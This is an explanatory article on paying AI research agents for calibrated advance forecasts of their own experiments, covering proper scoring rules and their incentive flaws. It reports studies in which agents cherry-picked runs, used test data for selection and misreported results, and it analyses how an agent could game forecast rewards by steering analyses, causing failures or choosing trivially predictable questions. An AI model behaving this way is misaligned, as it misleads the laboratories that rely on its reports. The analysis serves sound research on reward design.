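# Rewarding AI research agents for calibrated predictions of their own experiments

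## What does it mean to reward a research agent for predicting its own results?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and reports the results with little human help. Most current ones consist of a large language model connected to a computer on which it can write and run code. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses a slightly wider definition, which includes any such system that carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. Developers can improve these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a formula gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. The obvious choice is to reward the quality of the results, but developers can also reward the accuracy of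 the agent's predictions. In that case, the agent states how probable the outcomes are before each experiment, and its reward is higher the closer that statement is to what happens.

### What a research agent does

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to improve its recipe for training a language model, meaning the choice of data and the training settings. The agent reads the existing code and some of the literature, proposes a change, and writes the code for it. It then trains one model with the old recipe and another with the new one, and tests both on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. It uses the scores to decide what to try next. After some number of rounds, it decides which results to keep and writes them up. The running example is a single round, in which the agent tests whether one change to the recipe raises the benchmark score by at least one point.

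Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, divide the same work into four stages: generating a hypothesis, executing experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. Between the experiments and the paper, the two systems they examined use an internal reward function to choose which attempts to pursue and report. Agent Laboratory scores every finished run from 0 to 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 compares several candidate experiments and picks the most promising.

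### What goes wrong when good results earn the reward

Machine-learning researchers conventionally divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, for choosing between versions, and a test set, which they use once at the end. Anyone who chooses between versions by their test scores will overstate how well the winner works. Luo and colleagues checked whether two AI research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, kept to this convention. For each of 20 research projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on every measure. Then they inverted only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test set would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results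 when it saw the original scores, but it did so in 49% of 200 trials with the inverted scores. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

Chance can do similar damage without any misuse of test data, because benchmark scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of programming tasks. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. In the running example, suppose the laboratory knows the old recipe's score exactly, the new recipe is no better, and single-run scores are normally distributed around the true score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The useless change will then show a gain of one point or more about a quarter of the time. An agent that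 tries ten useless changes has roughly a 95% chance of seeing at least one such gain, and if it is rewarded for gains, it has an incentive to report that one and stop.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the improvements that agents claimed with the execution logs of 119 runs on tasks in language-model training, chip design and training speed. Only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real. Cheating seems to explain little of the gap between claimed and real improvements. On one of the three benchmarks, a language model also checked runs for attempts to manipulate the evaluation, scoring a clean run 1 and a run with a single attempt 0.5. The six models averaged between 0.77 and 0.96, so more than half of each model's runs were clean.

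An agent's write-up can also misreport its results. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 data in which they had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that even a perfect method should score no more than about 80% or 70% on the test set. Three of the 20 runs reported 100%. The system had sometimes tested itself on a subset of the data, or on data it had made itself, and the final paper did not always disclose this. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer benchmark on which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check. The researchers traced individual numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The pass rate depends on the judge (a second AI judge, given 30 of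 the submissions, passed twice as many), but these misplaced numbers are harder to attribute to the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all.

Agents do not always misrepresent their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read every model call and all the code from two attempts to work on questions from unpublished conference submissions, and found nothing hidden or misrepresented. Seven of the eleven people whose expectations the researchers report had expected cherry-picking, but the agents began with marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Some collaborators objected that settling early on a negative result is close to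 gaming the reward, which is a fair worry about any scheme that gives high rewards for failures. Two case studies cannot outweigh the larger samples, but none of the larger studies isolates a training reward as the cause of what it found, either. The experiment with inverted test scores comes nearest, but its reward function selects among finished results and does not train the model.

Even a careful reader often can't catch these problems in the finished report. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, told one agent to find that vitamin D is associated with less depression and another to find no link, and both succeeded on the same health survey with defensible methods. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got opposing conclusions from the same data just by assigning agents different personas, and 78% of the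 resulting reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot four kinds of flaw in AI-written research. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, when guessing would give 50%, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. But such material is often missing, and only 38% of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues reviewed release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

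### Paying for the forecast

The alternative moves the agent's commitment to a point before the result exists. It runs as follows.

1. The agent fixes a design: the change to the recipe, the benchmark, the number of training runs and the rule that will decide whether the change worked.
2. The agent states an advance forecast, a probability (or a whole probability distribution) for the outcome, and something outside the agent's control records it.
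3. The agent runs the experiment as designed.
4. An evaluator, which may be a program or a person but is not the agent, applies the rule from step 1 and settles the forecast.
5. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into the reward.

In the running example, the agent forecasts a 70% chance that the change raises the score by at least one point. Under the Brier reward, which the next few paragraphs explain, it earns 0.91 if the change works and 0.51 if it does not. A 10% forecast would earn 0.99 if the change failed, the same as a 90% forecast if it succeeded. The scheme is attractive because it rewards predicting a failure as much as predicting a success. The agent also gains nothing by running the same experiment ten times and writing up the luckiest run, because the rule in step 1 fixes in advance which runs count. All this assumes that the agent did not secretly run the experiment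 before making its forecast. A separate section covers the record-keeping needed to check this.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a score. Most formulas that intuitively reward accuracy also reward misreporting. The simplest one gives a score of 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under this formula, an agent that believes the event has a 70% chance of happening and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it claims certainty, it expects 0.70, so training on this formula would teach it to exaggerate.

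A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to report a forecast other than the one the agent believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the standard definition. Let P be the probability distribution the forecaster believes and F the one it reports. The rule is proper if no report F has a higher expected score under P than P itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The definition assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event, as the computer scientist John McCarthy spelled out in 1956. A weather forecaster can't influence the weather, but an agent that runs the experiment it is forecasting may be able to influence the result.

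The best-known strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. Written as a reward, with p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

Brier reward = 1 − (p − y)².

To see why honesty is the best policy, let b be the agent's true belief and p whatever it chooses to report. With probability b the event happens and the agent earns 1 − (1 − p)². With probability 1 − b it does not, and the agent earns 1 − p². The expected reward is

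b[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − b)[1 − p²] = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)².

The term b(1 − b) depends only on the belief, so the report doesn't affect it. The last term is a square, so it lowers the expected reward unless p = b. In the running example, honestly reporting 70% has an expected reward of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. Reporting 90% lowers it to 0.75, and reporting 100% lowers it to 0.70.

The proof concerns what the agent expects before the experiment, not which result it would prefer once it has made its prediction. The agent scores 0.91 if the change works and 0.51 if it doesn't, so the 0.40 difference gives it a stake in the change working.

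Adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the honest report optimal. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, drops the 1 and uses −(p − y)², and it gives −1 to an agent that fails to produce a valid probability. The main alternative to the Brier reward is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper and gives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) places both in one family of rules with two adjustable parameters, with the logarithmic score as a limiting case. Unequal parameters can penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

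The two differ in how they treat a confident mistake. In the running example, the logarithmic score is −0.36 if the change works and −1.20 if it fails. If the agent had said 99%, its score after a failure would be −4.6, and at 99.9% it would be −6.9. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, while the Brier reward never drops below 0. Under the logarithmic score, one confident mistake can therefore outweigh many ordinary rewards, which is awkward in training.

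*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a further reason to prefer the Brier version, from a method for teaching language models to state their confidence. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses the squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a chance c of being right and says so, its expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², which is never negative. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the expected reward at c = 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The guide attributes this to the logarithmic penalty having no limit. The arithmetic suggests that the weight of the penalty matters at least as much, since doubling the squared error would also make the expected reward negative for a model with a 40% chance of being right. This matters for research agents because a laboratory may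 well want to add a forecast score to a reward for results, and the combined reward can encourage bad behavior even if each part is sensible alone.

Many experiments return a number, and a threshold such as "at least one point" throws most of it away. The continuous ranked probability score handles the number directly. The agent reports a whole distribution for the gain. With X and X′ standing for two independent draws from that distribution and y for the gain that the experiment finds, the score is

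E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E means the average over draws. Lower is better, so a reward would use its negative. The first part measures how far the forecast lies from the result; the second gives some credit back for an honest spread. Boeken and colleagues list the same formula under the name of energy score, which also covers outcomes with several dimensions, and note that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite average size.

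Suppose the agent forecasts the gain as a bell curve centred on 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the chance of at least one point at about 69%. The score, where lower is better, is 0.30 if the gain comes out at 1.1 and 0.37 if it comes out at 0.9. The yes-or-no version would have given rewards of 0.91 and 0.51 for these nearly identical results. The score also favours a narrow forecast when its narrowness is justified. On a gain of exactly 1.5, a curve with a standard deviation of 3 would score 0.70, against 0.23 for the narrower one. On a loss of half a point the wider curve does better, scoring 1.21 against 1.45.

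### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that a 70% forecast is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated agent gives 70% will not happen. One experiment therefore can't show whether 70% was a good forecast.

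Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed changes to the recipe will work. A forecaster who knows only that base rate and gives every change a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts cannot help a laboratory decide which change to try first because they are all the same. They lack discrimination, the degree to which forecasts differ between events that happen and events that do not.

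A second forecaster gives each of 20 changes a 60% chance of working, and 12 of them work. It gives each of the other 80 a 10% chance, and 8 of those work. This forecaster is just as well calibrated as the base-rate forecaster and far more informative, so its average Brier reward is higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.84. A third forecaster sorts the changes into the same two groups but is overconfident, giving 90% to the promising group and 0% to the rest. Its average reward is 0.854, because overconfidence removes most of the gain from sorting the changes.

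The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this accounting works in general, a result that *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, takes as its starting point. In terms of the reward,

average Brier reward = 1 − uncertainty − miscalibration + discrimination.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the forecaster cannot change it for a given set of events. Discrimination adds 0.04 to the second and third forecasters' scores, and miscalibration subtracts 0.026 from the third's. Informed and uninformed forecasters get similar scores in this example. A forecaster that knows the base rate but has no idea which changes will work scores 0.84, and it would score higher if the experiments were more predictable. An agent that chooses its own experiments could presumably raise its score by choosing predictable ones.

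### Where the idea comes from

The nearest existing practice is preregistration, which means recording hypotheses, methods and analysis in a dated document before collecting the data. Psychologists took it up in the 2010s after large replication projects failed to reproduce many results. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* cites estimates that less than half of the field's published findings would replicate. Part of the blame fell on p-hacking, which is trying out analyses until one crosses the threshold for statistical significance, and on HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Both present an explanation of the data as a prediction of it, which is harder to hide when there is a dated plan.

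Researchers disagree about whether preregistration works. Choi reports that researchers often deviate from their registered plans and that nearly half of the preregistrations in one large repository remain unpublished. A prominent study claiming that preregistration and related methods lead to highly replicable findings was retracted after critics noticed, among other problems, that its main claim about these methods had not been preregistered. Registered Reports look better. In this format, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the results are, and the published papers contain fewer positive results than ordinary papers do. Rewarding accurate forecasts is similar, since in both cases the researcher's reward no longer depends on a positive finding. The case for some such discipline is stronger when experiments cost little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*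 (2026), which concerns studies that use AI agents as participants, notes that the cost of one more run used to limit how many variants a researcher would try, and that this cost is now close to zero.

Preregistration reflects an older view in the philosophy of science, predictivism, which holds that predicting a result supports a hypothesis better than explaining it afterwards. Choi illustrates it with a thought experiment from the philosopher Patrick Maher. Someone flips a coin 99 times. Peter, who sees none of the flips, predicts all 99 correctly, while Adel watches them and writes them down. Both then predict heads for the hundredth flip. Their claims about the 100 flips are identical, yet it seems right to trust Peter's and to give Adel's a probability of one half. Peter's 99 successes are evidence that he has a reliable method, even if we don't know what it is, while Adel's list is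 evidence only of accurate observation. A research agent's record of scored forecasts would similarly help a laboratory judge how far to trust the agent's next claim.

Most philosophers in this debate think it matters whether a result was used to make the claim, not just which came first. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but scientists still took it as strong confirmation because Einstein had not used the drift to build the theory. By the same standard, a research agent's forecast dated before the official run is not a prediction if the agent has already seen the answer in an unofficial run.

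The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market in bets on scientific claims, which he called idea futures. It would have two features that preregistration lacks, explicit probabilities and payment for being right. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that academics are rewarded "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". In such a market, Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries thought his theory of continental drift impossible, could have offered bets on it at odds of 1 to 4. His opponents would then have had to accept the implied 20% chance or bet money to lower it. Economists and psychologists have since run similar prediction markets on replication studies, and Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* describes some of them.

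Hanson's scheme pays researchers for moving other people's opinions towards the truth, which is slightly different from rewarding an agent for its own forecast. In one of his invented examples, a foundation subsidises a market on whether the electron neutrino weighs more than a certain amount, and the price settles at a chance of about 5%. A laboratory spends $300,000 on measuring the mass and learns in secret that the chance is at most 0.1%. It buys bets against a high mass, publishes its result, persuades the other traders and sells at a profit of $400,000. The laboratory bets after its experiment, whereas the agent makes its forecast beforehand. Hanson also wanted researchers to gain less for being right when the majority agrees with them than when it disagrees. Under the Brier reward, an agent that gives a change a 70% chance of working and turns out to be right receives 0.91, whatever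 others in the laboratory expected.

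## Does such a reward make the agent indifferent to which result occurs?

Good scientists are supposed not to mind how an experiment turns out, but the Brier reward makes a research agent indifferent in only some senses. The formula gives success no advantage over failure, so a well-predicted failure can earn 0.99. It also discourages the agent from shifting its forecast towards the result it hopes for, as long as the agent cannot affect the outcome. But once the forecast is on record, the agent's reward still depends on the result, as it must under any rule that gives the agent a reason to report its beliefs.

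### Equal treatment of success and failure

The Brier reward for a given result is the same whether the laboratory asks for the probability that a change will work or the probability that it will fail, since a 70% forecast of success is a 30% forecast of failure. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such rules symmetric, meaning that relabelling the outcomes along with their probabilities leaves the score unchanged. The logarithmic score is also symmetric.

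Some proper rules reward one result more than the other. Suppose the laboratory added 0.4 to the reward whenever the change failed. Honesty would still be the agent's best forecasting policy, because its forecast would not affect the bonus, but a certain and correct forecast of failure would earn 1.4 and one of success only 1. There can be good reasons for asymmetry. Gneiting and Raftery cite the decision analyst Robert Winkler, who argued that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately. An honest agent's expected Brier reward is lowest when it gives the change a 50% chance of working. In a field where a fifth of all changes work, however, the forecast that requires the least knowledge is 20%, and an asymmetric rule can put the lowest expected reward there.

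### Wishful forecasts

An honest forecast maximises the agent's expected Brier reward whichever result it hopes for. Suppose the laboratory also gives the agent a bonus of 1 if the change works. An agent that thinks the change has a 70% chance of working expects 0.7 from the bonus whatever it reports, so its best forecast is still 70%.

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, name a second condition for honest reports, besides the forecaster's lack of influence over the event. The event must affect the forecaster only through the reward for predicting it. The bonus breaks this condition, and the arithmetic above holds only because it assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average reward. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average in exchange for less variation. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its total reward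 and believes a result has a 70% chance will report about 62% under the Brier reward alone, because a forecast nearer 50% narrows the gap between its two possible rewards. With the bonus, it will report exactly 50%, because the lower forecast earns a higher reward when the agent misses the bonus. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, combined theory with an experiment and found that a stake in the event, the size of the payments and the chance to hedge all distort the reports of risk-averse forecasters under every proper scoring rule.

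A laboratory that knew the agent's attitude to risk could correct for it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) characterises the rules that give a forecaster with a known degree of risk aversion an incentive to report honestly. The forecaster's utilities from the payments must form an ordinary proper scoring rule.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so this problem is probably smaller for a trained agent than for a person. But some training procedures do not maximise the average. For example, training might reinforce only the better-scoring of two attempts at the same forecast. If the change has a 70% chance of working, a report of 100% will beat an honest report of 70% in 70% of cases, so the agent learns to exaggerate even though the scoring rule is proper.

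The guarantee also fails if the agent can influence the outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models an expert whose forecast pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. If the expert raises an honest forecast slightly, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the strength of the pull times the difference between the reward if the event happens and the reward if it doesn't. At 70%, the Brier reward is 0.40 higher if the event happens, so the expert gains by forecasting slightly above 70%. Chan proves that under symmetric strictly proper rules, an honest forecast of any uncertain event can be optimal only at 50%, where the two rewards are equal.

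### The stake in the outcome

The agent's stake in the outcome is the difference between its reward if the event happens and its reward if it doesn't, for the same forecast. Every rule that rewards honesty provably creates such a stake.

Let S(p, 1) be the pay for a forecast p if the event happens and S(p, 0) the pay if it does not. An agent that believes b and reports p expects

b S(p, 1) + (1 − b) S(p, 0).

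Plotted against b, this is a straight line. It runs from S(p, 0) at b = 0 to S(p, 1) at b = 1, so its slope is the stake. Each possible report has its own line, and a rule is proper if, at every belief b, the line for the honest report is at least as high as all the others. Let G(b) be the height of that line, which is what an honest agent expects to earn. Since G follows the highest of a set of straight lines, it is convex, which means that it can bend upwards but never downwards. The line for report p touches G at p and never rises above it, so it is the tangent there, with slope G′(p). Any proper rule for a yes-or-no event can therefore be written as

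S(p, y) = G(p) + G′(p)(y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Subtracting the second case from the first gives

stake = S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) = G′(p).

This is the Savage representation, named after the mathematician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version that allows for curves with corners. They also prove the converse, that every convex G yields a proper rule and every strictly convex G a strictly proper one. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends picturing this as a drawing, in which a tangent touches the curve at the reported probability. The tangent's height at probability 1 is the reward for "yes", and its height at probability 0 is the reward for "no". The two rewards can be equal only if the tangent is flat.

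Under a strictly proper rule, the stake also has to rise with the forecast. Take two forecasts p and q, with q the larger, and call their stakes D(p) and D(q). An agent that believes p does better to report p than q, so

S(p, 0) + pD(p) > S(q, 0) + pD(q).

An agent that believes q does better to report q, so

S(q, 0) + qD(q) > S(p, 0) + qD(p).

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives (q − p)(D(q) − D(p)) > 0, so D(q) > D(p) whenever q > p. Because D always rises with the forecast, it can equal zero at most once, so at most one forecast leaves the agent indifferent to the result.

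For the Brier reward, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and the stake is 2p − 1. The stake is 0.4 at the running example's forecast of 70%, and it is zero only at 50%. At 10% it is −0.8, so an agent that expected the change to fail earns 0.8 less if the change works than if it fails. Under the logarithmic score, the stake is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 at 70% and 4.6 at 99%, and has no upper limit.

The reward can create a preference where there was none. Oka and colleagues describe a worker who has to predict whether she will photograph a place by day or by night. On a cloudy day she values the two equally, at 5 each, and plans to toss a coin. Allowing for the chances of sun and rain, she honestly forecasts an 80% chance of working by day. Their scoring rule then pays her 4.85 if she works by day and 1.21 if she works by night. On a cloudy day the totals are now 9.85 and 6.21, so she prefers to work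 by day instead of tossing the coin.

When the agent forecasts a number, it has a stake in the result being close to its forecast. With the earlier bell curve centred on 1.5 points, gains of 0.5 and 2.5 both have a continuous ranked probability score of 0.60, which is worse than the 0.23 for a gain of exactly 1.5. The agent would lose as much reward from a gain one point above its forecast as from a gain one point below it.

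### Trying to remove the stake

Shrinking the reward is the most obvious remedy, but it weakens the incentive for honesty by the same factor. Dividing the reward by ten cuts the stake at 70% from 0.4 to 0.04. It also cuts the expected loss for an agent that believes 70% and reports 100% from 0.09 to 0.009.

If a designer keeps the pay for success fixed, a proper rule stays proper only if the pay for failure changes by the same amount for every forecast. Pruss (2026) proves this in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, with a possible exception at a forecast of exactly 100%. Adding a constant changes which forecast leaves the agent indifferent, but doesn't make it indifferent over a wider range of forecasts. With an extra 0.4 for failure, an agent that says 70% earns 0.91 either way, but one that says 50%, which was indifferent before, now earns 0.4 more if the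 experiment fails. Subtracting a baseline forecast's score from the agent's moves the indifference point in the same way.

The designer could also let the extra reward for failure vary with the forecast so that it always cancels the difference in reward between success and failure. Adding 2p − 1 for failure does this exactly, and the reward becomes 1 − (1 − p)² whether or not the change works. The agent then reports 100% every time, whatever it believes. No reward that is independent of the result can elicit the agent's belief about it, because that belief can't affect which report earns the most. If the reward is also the same for every report, honesty earns exactly as much as lying. Boeken and colleagues therefore count constant rules as proper, although such rules give the agent no reason to be honest.

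A rule can make the agent indifferent to the result over a range of forecasts if the laboratory doesn't need to tell those forecasts apart. Suppose it wants to know only whether a change has at least a 20% chance of working. It could pay 0 for any lower forecast, and for any higher one 0.8 if the change works and −0.2 if it fails. An honest agent that believes the change has probability b of working expects b − 0.2 from a higher forecast, so it makes one only when b exceeds 20%. An agent below the threshold has no stake in the result, but the laboratory can't tell whether its belief is 1% or 19%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Mark Schervish that generalises this trade-off. In effect, the rise in the stake between two forecasts measures how much weight the rule puts on telling them apart, and the Brier reward spreads that weight evenly.

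In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues find rules for yes-or-no events that keep the stake small relative to the penalty for misreporting. In these rules, the stake grows exponentially with the forecast, and misreports are penalized far more at some forecasts than at others. For example, if the stake is proportional to e to the power of 10p, where p is the forecast, the penalty for a small misreport of a given size is about 3,000 times as large near 90% as near 10%. An agent trained on such a reward might never learn to forecast unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule offering the same protection is similarly uneven. The stake in the exponential rule is also positive at every forecast, so the agent always prefers the event to happen.

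### Three rewards for the same experiment

The more freedom the agent has after the run, the more a stake in the result matters. In the running example, it could choose the wording of the test prompts, the model's randomness setting and the program that extracts answers from the model's text. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that such choices combine into far more possible analyses than researchers usually face in studies of people. If the true gain is close to one point, some versions will probably show 1.1 and others 0.9. The table compares what three rewards would encourage the agent to do with that freedom.

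| Reward | Result the agent prefers before forecasting | Result the agent prefers after forecasting | Temptation in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the change works, 0 if not | Success | Success, whatever it forecast | Find a version that shows a gain of at least one point |
| 1 for carrying out a sound registered design, whatever the result | Neither | Neither | Do less work, with no pull towards either result |
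| Brier reward | Neither, though it prefers experiments it can predict | Whichever result it gave more than 50% | Find a version that agrees with the forecast |

The second reward resembles a Registered Report, and its requirements can be demanding. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports studies of a reinforcement-learning method for language models. Before the runs, the researchers registered their hypotheses, main comparisons, random seeds and budgets, along with a margin within which two methods would count as equivalent. In each registration, they also stated how they would interpret every possible outcome. A laboratory could give the same reward for every study that meets this standard, and the reward would then give the agent no reason to prefer one result over another.

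Flat pay gives the agent no reason to forecast carefully. Chan shows that flat pay can support honest forecasts if the payer also audits them and penalises misreporting. In the model, a forecast is more likely to fail an audit the further it is from the true probability, so the agent does best by reporting honestly. Chan doubts that this carries over to AI systems, since it is unclear how to impose the penalty for a failed audit on an algorithm. The model also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false forecast, but an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one.

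The Brier reward gives the agent an incentive to find the result it predicted, rather than a positive one. Suppose the agent forecast a 10% chance of success and its first analysis shows a gain of 1.1 points, which counts as a success. Its reward is 0.19. If it then extracts the answers in a different way and the gain falls to 0.9, which counts as a failure, its reward rises to 0.99. If it were rewarded for positive results instead, the same agent would have stopped at 1.1.

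### Whether the new temptation is better than the old one

A defender of the scheme can accept all this and reply that removing the general preference for positive results is already an improvement. The earlier example of 100 proposed changes, of which 20 work, shows how large the improvement can be. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each success could gain 80 in total by reporting all 80 failures as successes. Suppose the agent instead receives the Brier reward and forecasts as well as the informed forecaster in that example, which gave 20 promising changes a 60% chance of working and the rest 10%. It would then gain only by misreporting results that went against its forecasts. Misreporting the 8 failures in the promising group would gain it 0.2 each, and misreporting the 8 successes in the other group would gain it 0.8 each, for a total of 8 instead of 80. For any calibrated forecaster,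 the average gain from misreporting can't exceed 0.125 per experiment, because the gain is large only when a strong forecast turns out wrong, which seldom happens.

However, four fifths of the remaining temptation to misreport comes from the 8 unexpected successes, which are the results the laboratory would most like to hear about. An agent that gave in would hide 8 of the 20 changes that work. A less informed agent, which predicted a 20% chance of success, the base rate, for every change, would gain by hiding all 20 and would never gain by reporting a failure as a success. The formula is symmetric, but in a field where most ideas fail, it mostly creates pressure to report failure. False failures may also be harder to correct than false successes, because people try to build on a reported success but have little reason to repeat a reported failure.

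The defender's reply is therefore strongest when the agent forecasts well and someone else settles the result by a rule that leaves the agent nothing to adjust. The reply also assumes that the laboratory gives no extra reward for success. A bonus of 1 for each change that works would raise the agent's stake in success from 2p − 1 to 2p. The agent would still forecast honestly if it is risk-neutral, but it would again prefer success at every forecast above zero.

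Some laboratories might want that. An agent with a negative stake earns more if the experiment fails, and it may be able to cause a failure, which is usually easier than causing a success. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company whose internal prediction market on a product launch gives staff a reason to sabotage the launch. They characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward actions the payer dislikes. For a single yes-or-no event that the payer wants to happen, the stake under such a rule must never be negative, and the Brier reward with a bonus of 1 meets this condition. According to the paper, the payer's costs relative to a mechanism without this protection grow, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of forecasters.

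## Can the agent score well by choosing easy predictions?

Because a research agent usually decides which experiments to run, it can raise its score without becoming a better forecaster. The Brier reward is higher on average when the outcome is easier to predict, so a pointless experiment with an obvious result can score higher than a useful one with an uncertain result. A laboratory can remove much of this advantage by rewarding the agent only for improving on a baseline forecast, but how well this works depends heavily on the quality of the baseline.

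### Why predictable experiments earn more

An agent that honestly reports its belief that an event has probability p expects a Brier reward of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at 50%, 0.79 at 70% and 0.98 at 98%. In the running example, the agent could replace the change it forecast at 70% with a thousandfold increase in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model during training) and forecast a 98% chance that training will collapse. Its expected reward would rise from 0.79 to 0.98, but the laboratory would learn almost nothing from the collapse.

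Other scoring rules have the same problem. The expected logarithmic score rises from −0.69 at 50% confidence to −0.10 at 98%. If the agent forecasts a number with a bell curve, its expected continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, is about 0.56 times the standard deviation, so it scores ten times better on a quantity that varies a tenth as much. Asymmetric rules have the problem too, because an honest agent's expected score is convex under every proper rule, and a convex curve is highest at one of its ends, where the agent is certain.

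*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a version of this problem in agents that minimise surprise, known as the Dark Room problem. An agent that tries to make its observations match its predictions does best to sit in a dark room, where it can predict everything. *SMiRL* (2019) uses this effect on purpose by rewarding agents for reaching states that resemble those they have already seen. In an unstable environment, they learn to reach a stable situation and stay there. That is useful for an agent that has to keep its balance, but a research agent is supposed to run experiments whose results it can't yet predict.

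Taking the choice of experiment away from the agent doesn't fully solve the problem if the agent's forecasts guide the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that applies well to a laboratory. Suppose the laboratory is considering two changes, with a 50% and a 25% chance of working. It asks the agent to forecast both, tests only the one with the higher forecast, and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. If the agent is honest, the laboratory tests the first change and the agent's expected score is −0.69. If the agent claims that the first change has only a 20% chance but forecasts the second honestly, the laboratory tests the second, which is less likely to work, and the agent's expected score rises to −0.56.

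Hudson also trained small models in a simulation where a decision-maker used their forecasts to choose one of eight actions. Models trained only for accuracy became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose and less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. The training method passed the effect of each forecast on the decision straight back to the model, which made manipulation easy to learn. A language model would have to find the same strategy by trial and error, and we can't infer from the simulation how often it would.

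### Ways to make a prediction easy

If the agent writes its own questions, it can score well even on a good experiment by asking something trivial about it. Under the earlier bell curve, centred on a gain of 1.5 points, the chance of a gain below five points is 99.98%. The agent could run the experiment the laboratory wanted, ask whether the gain will be below five points, and earn nearly the full reward for a forecast of no use to the laboratory.

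Vague wording has a similar effect. "The change will affect performance" is true after almost any result, because scores vary from run to run anyway. If the forecast is a range instead of a probability, the agent can widen it. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had agents predict a range for their score before testing each new algorithm for finding patterns in DNA. The ranges contained the result between 32% and 61% of the time, depending on the version of the system. The agents received no reward for these ranges, but if they had been rewarded whenever a range contained the result, they could have earned the reward every time by predicting a range from the lowest possible score to the highest.

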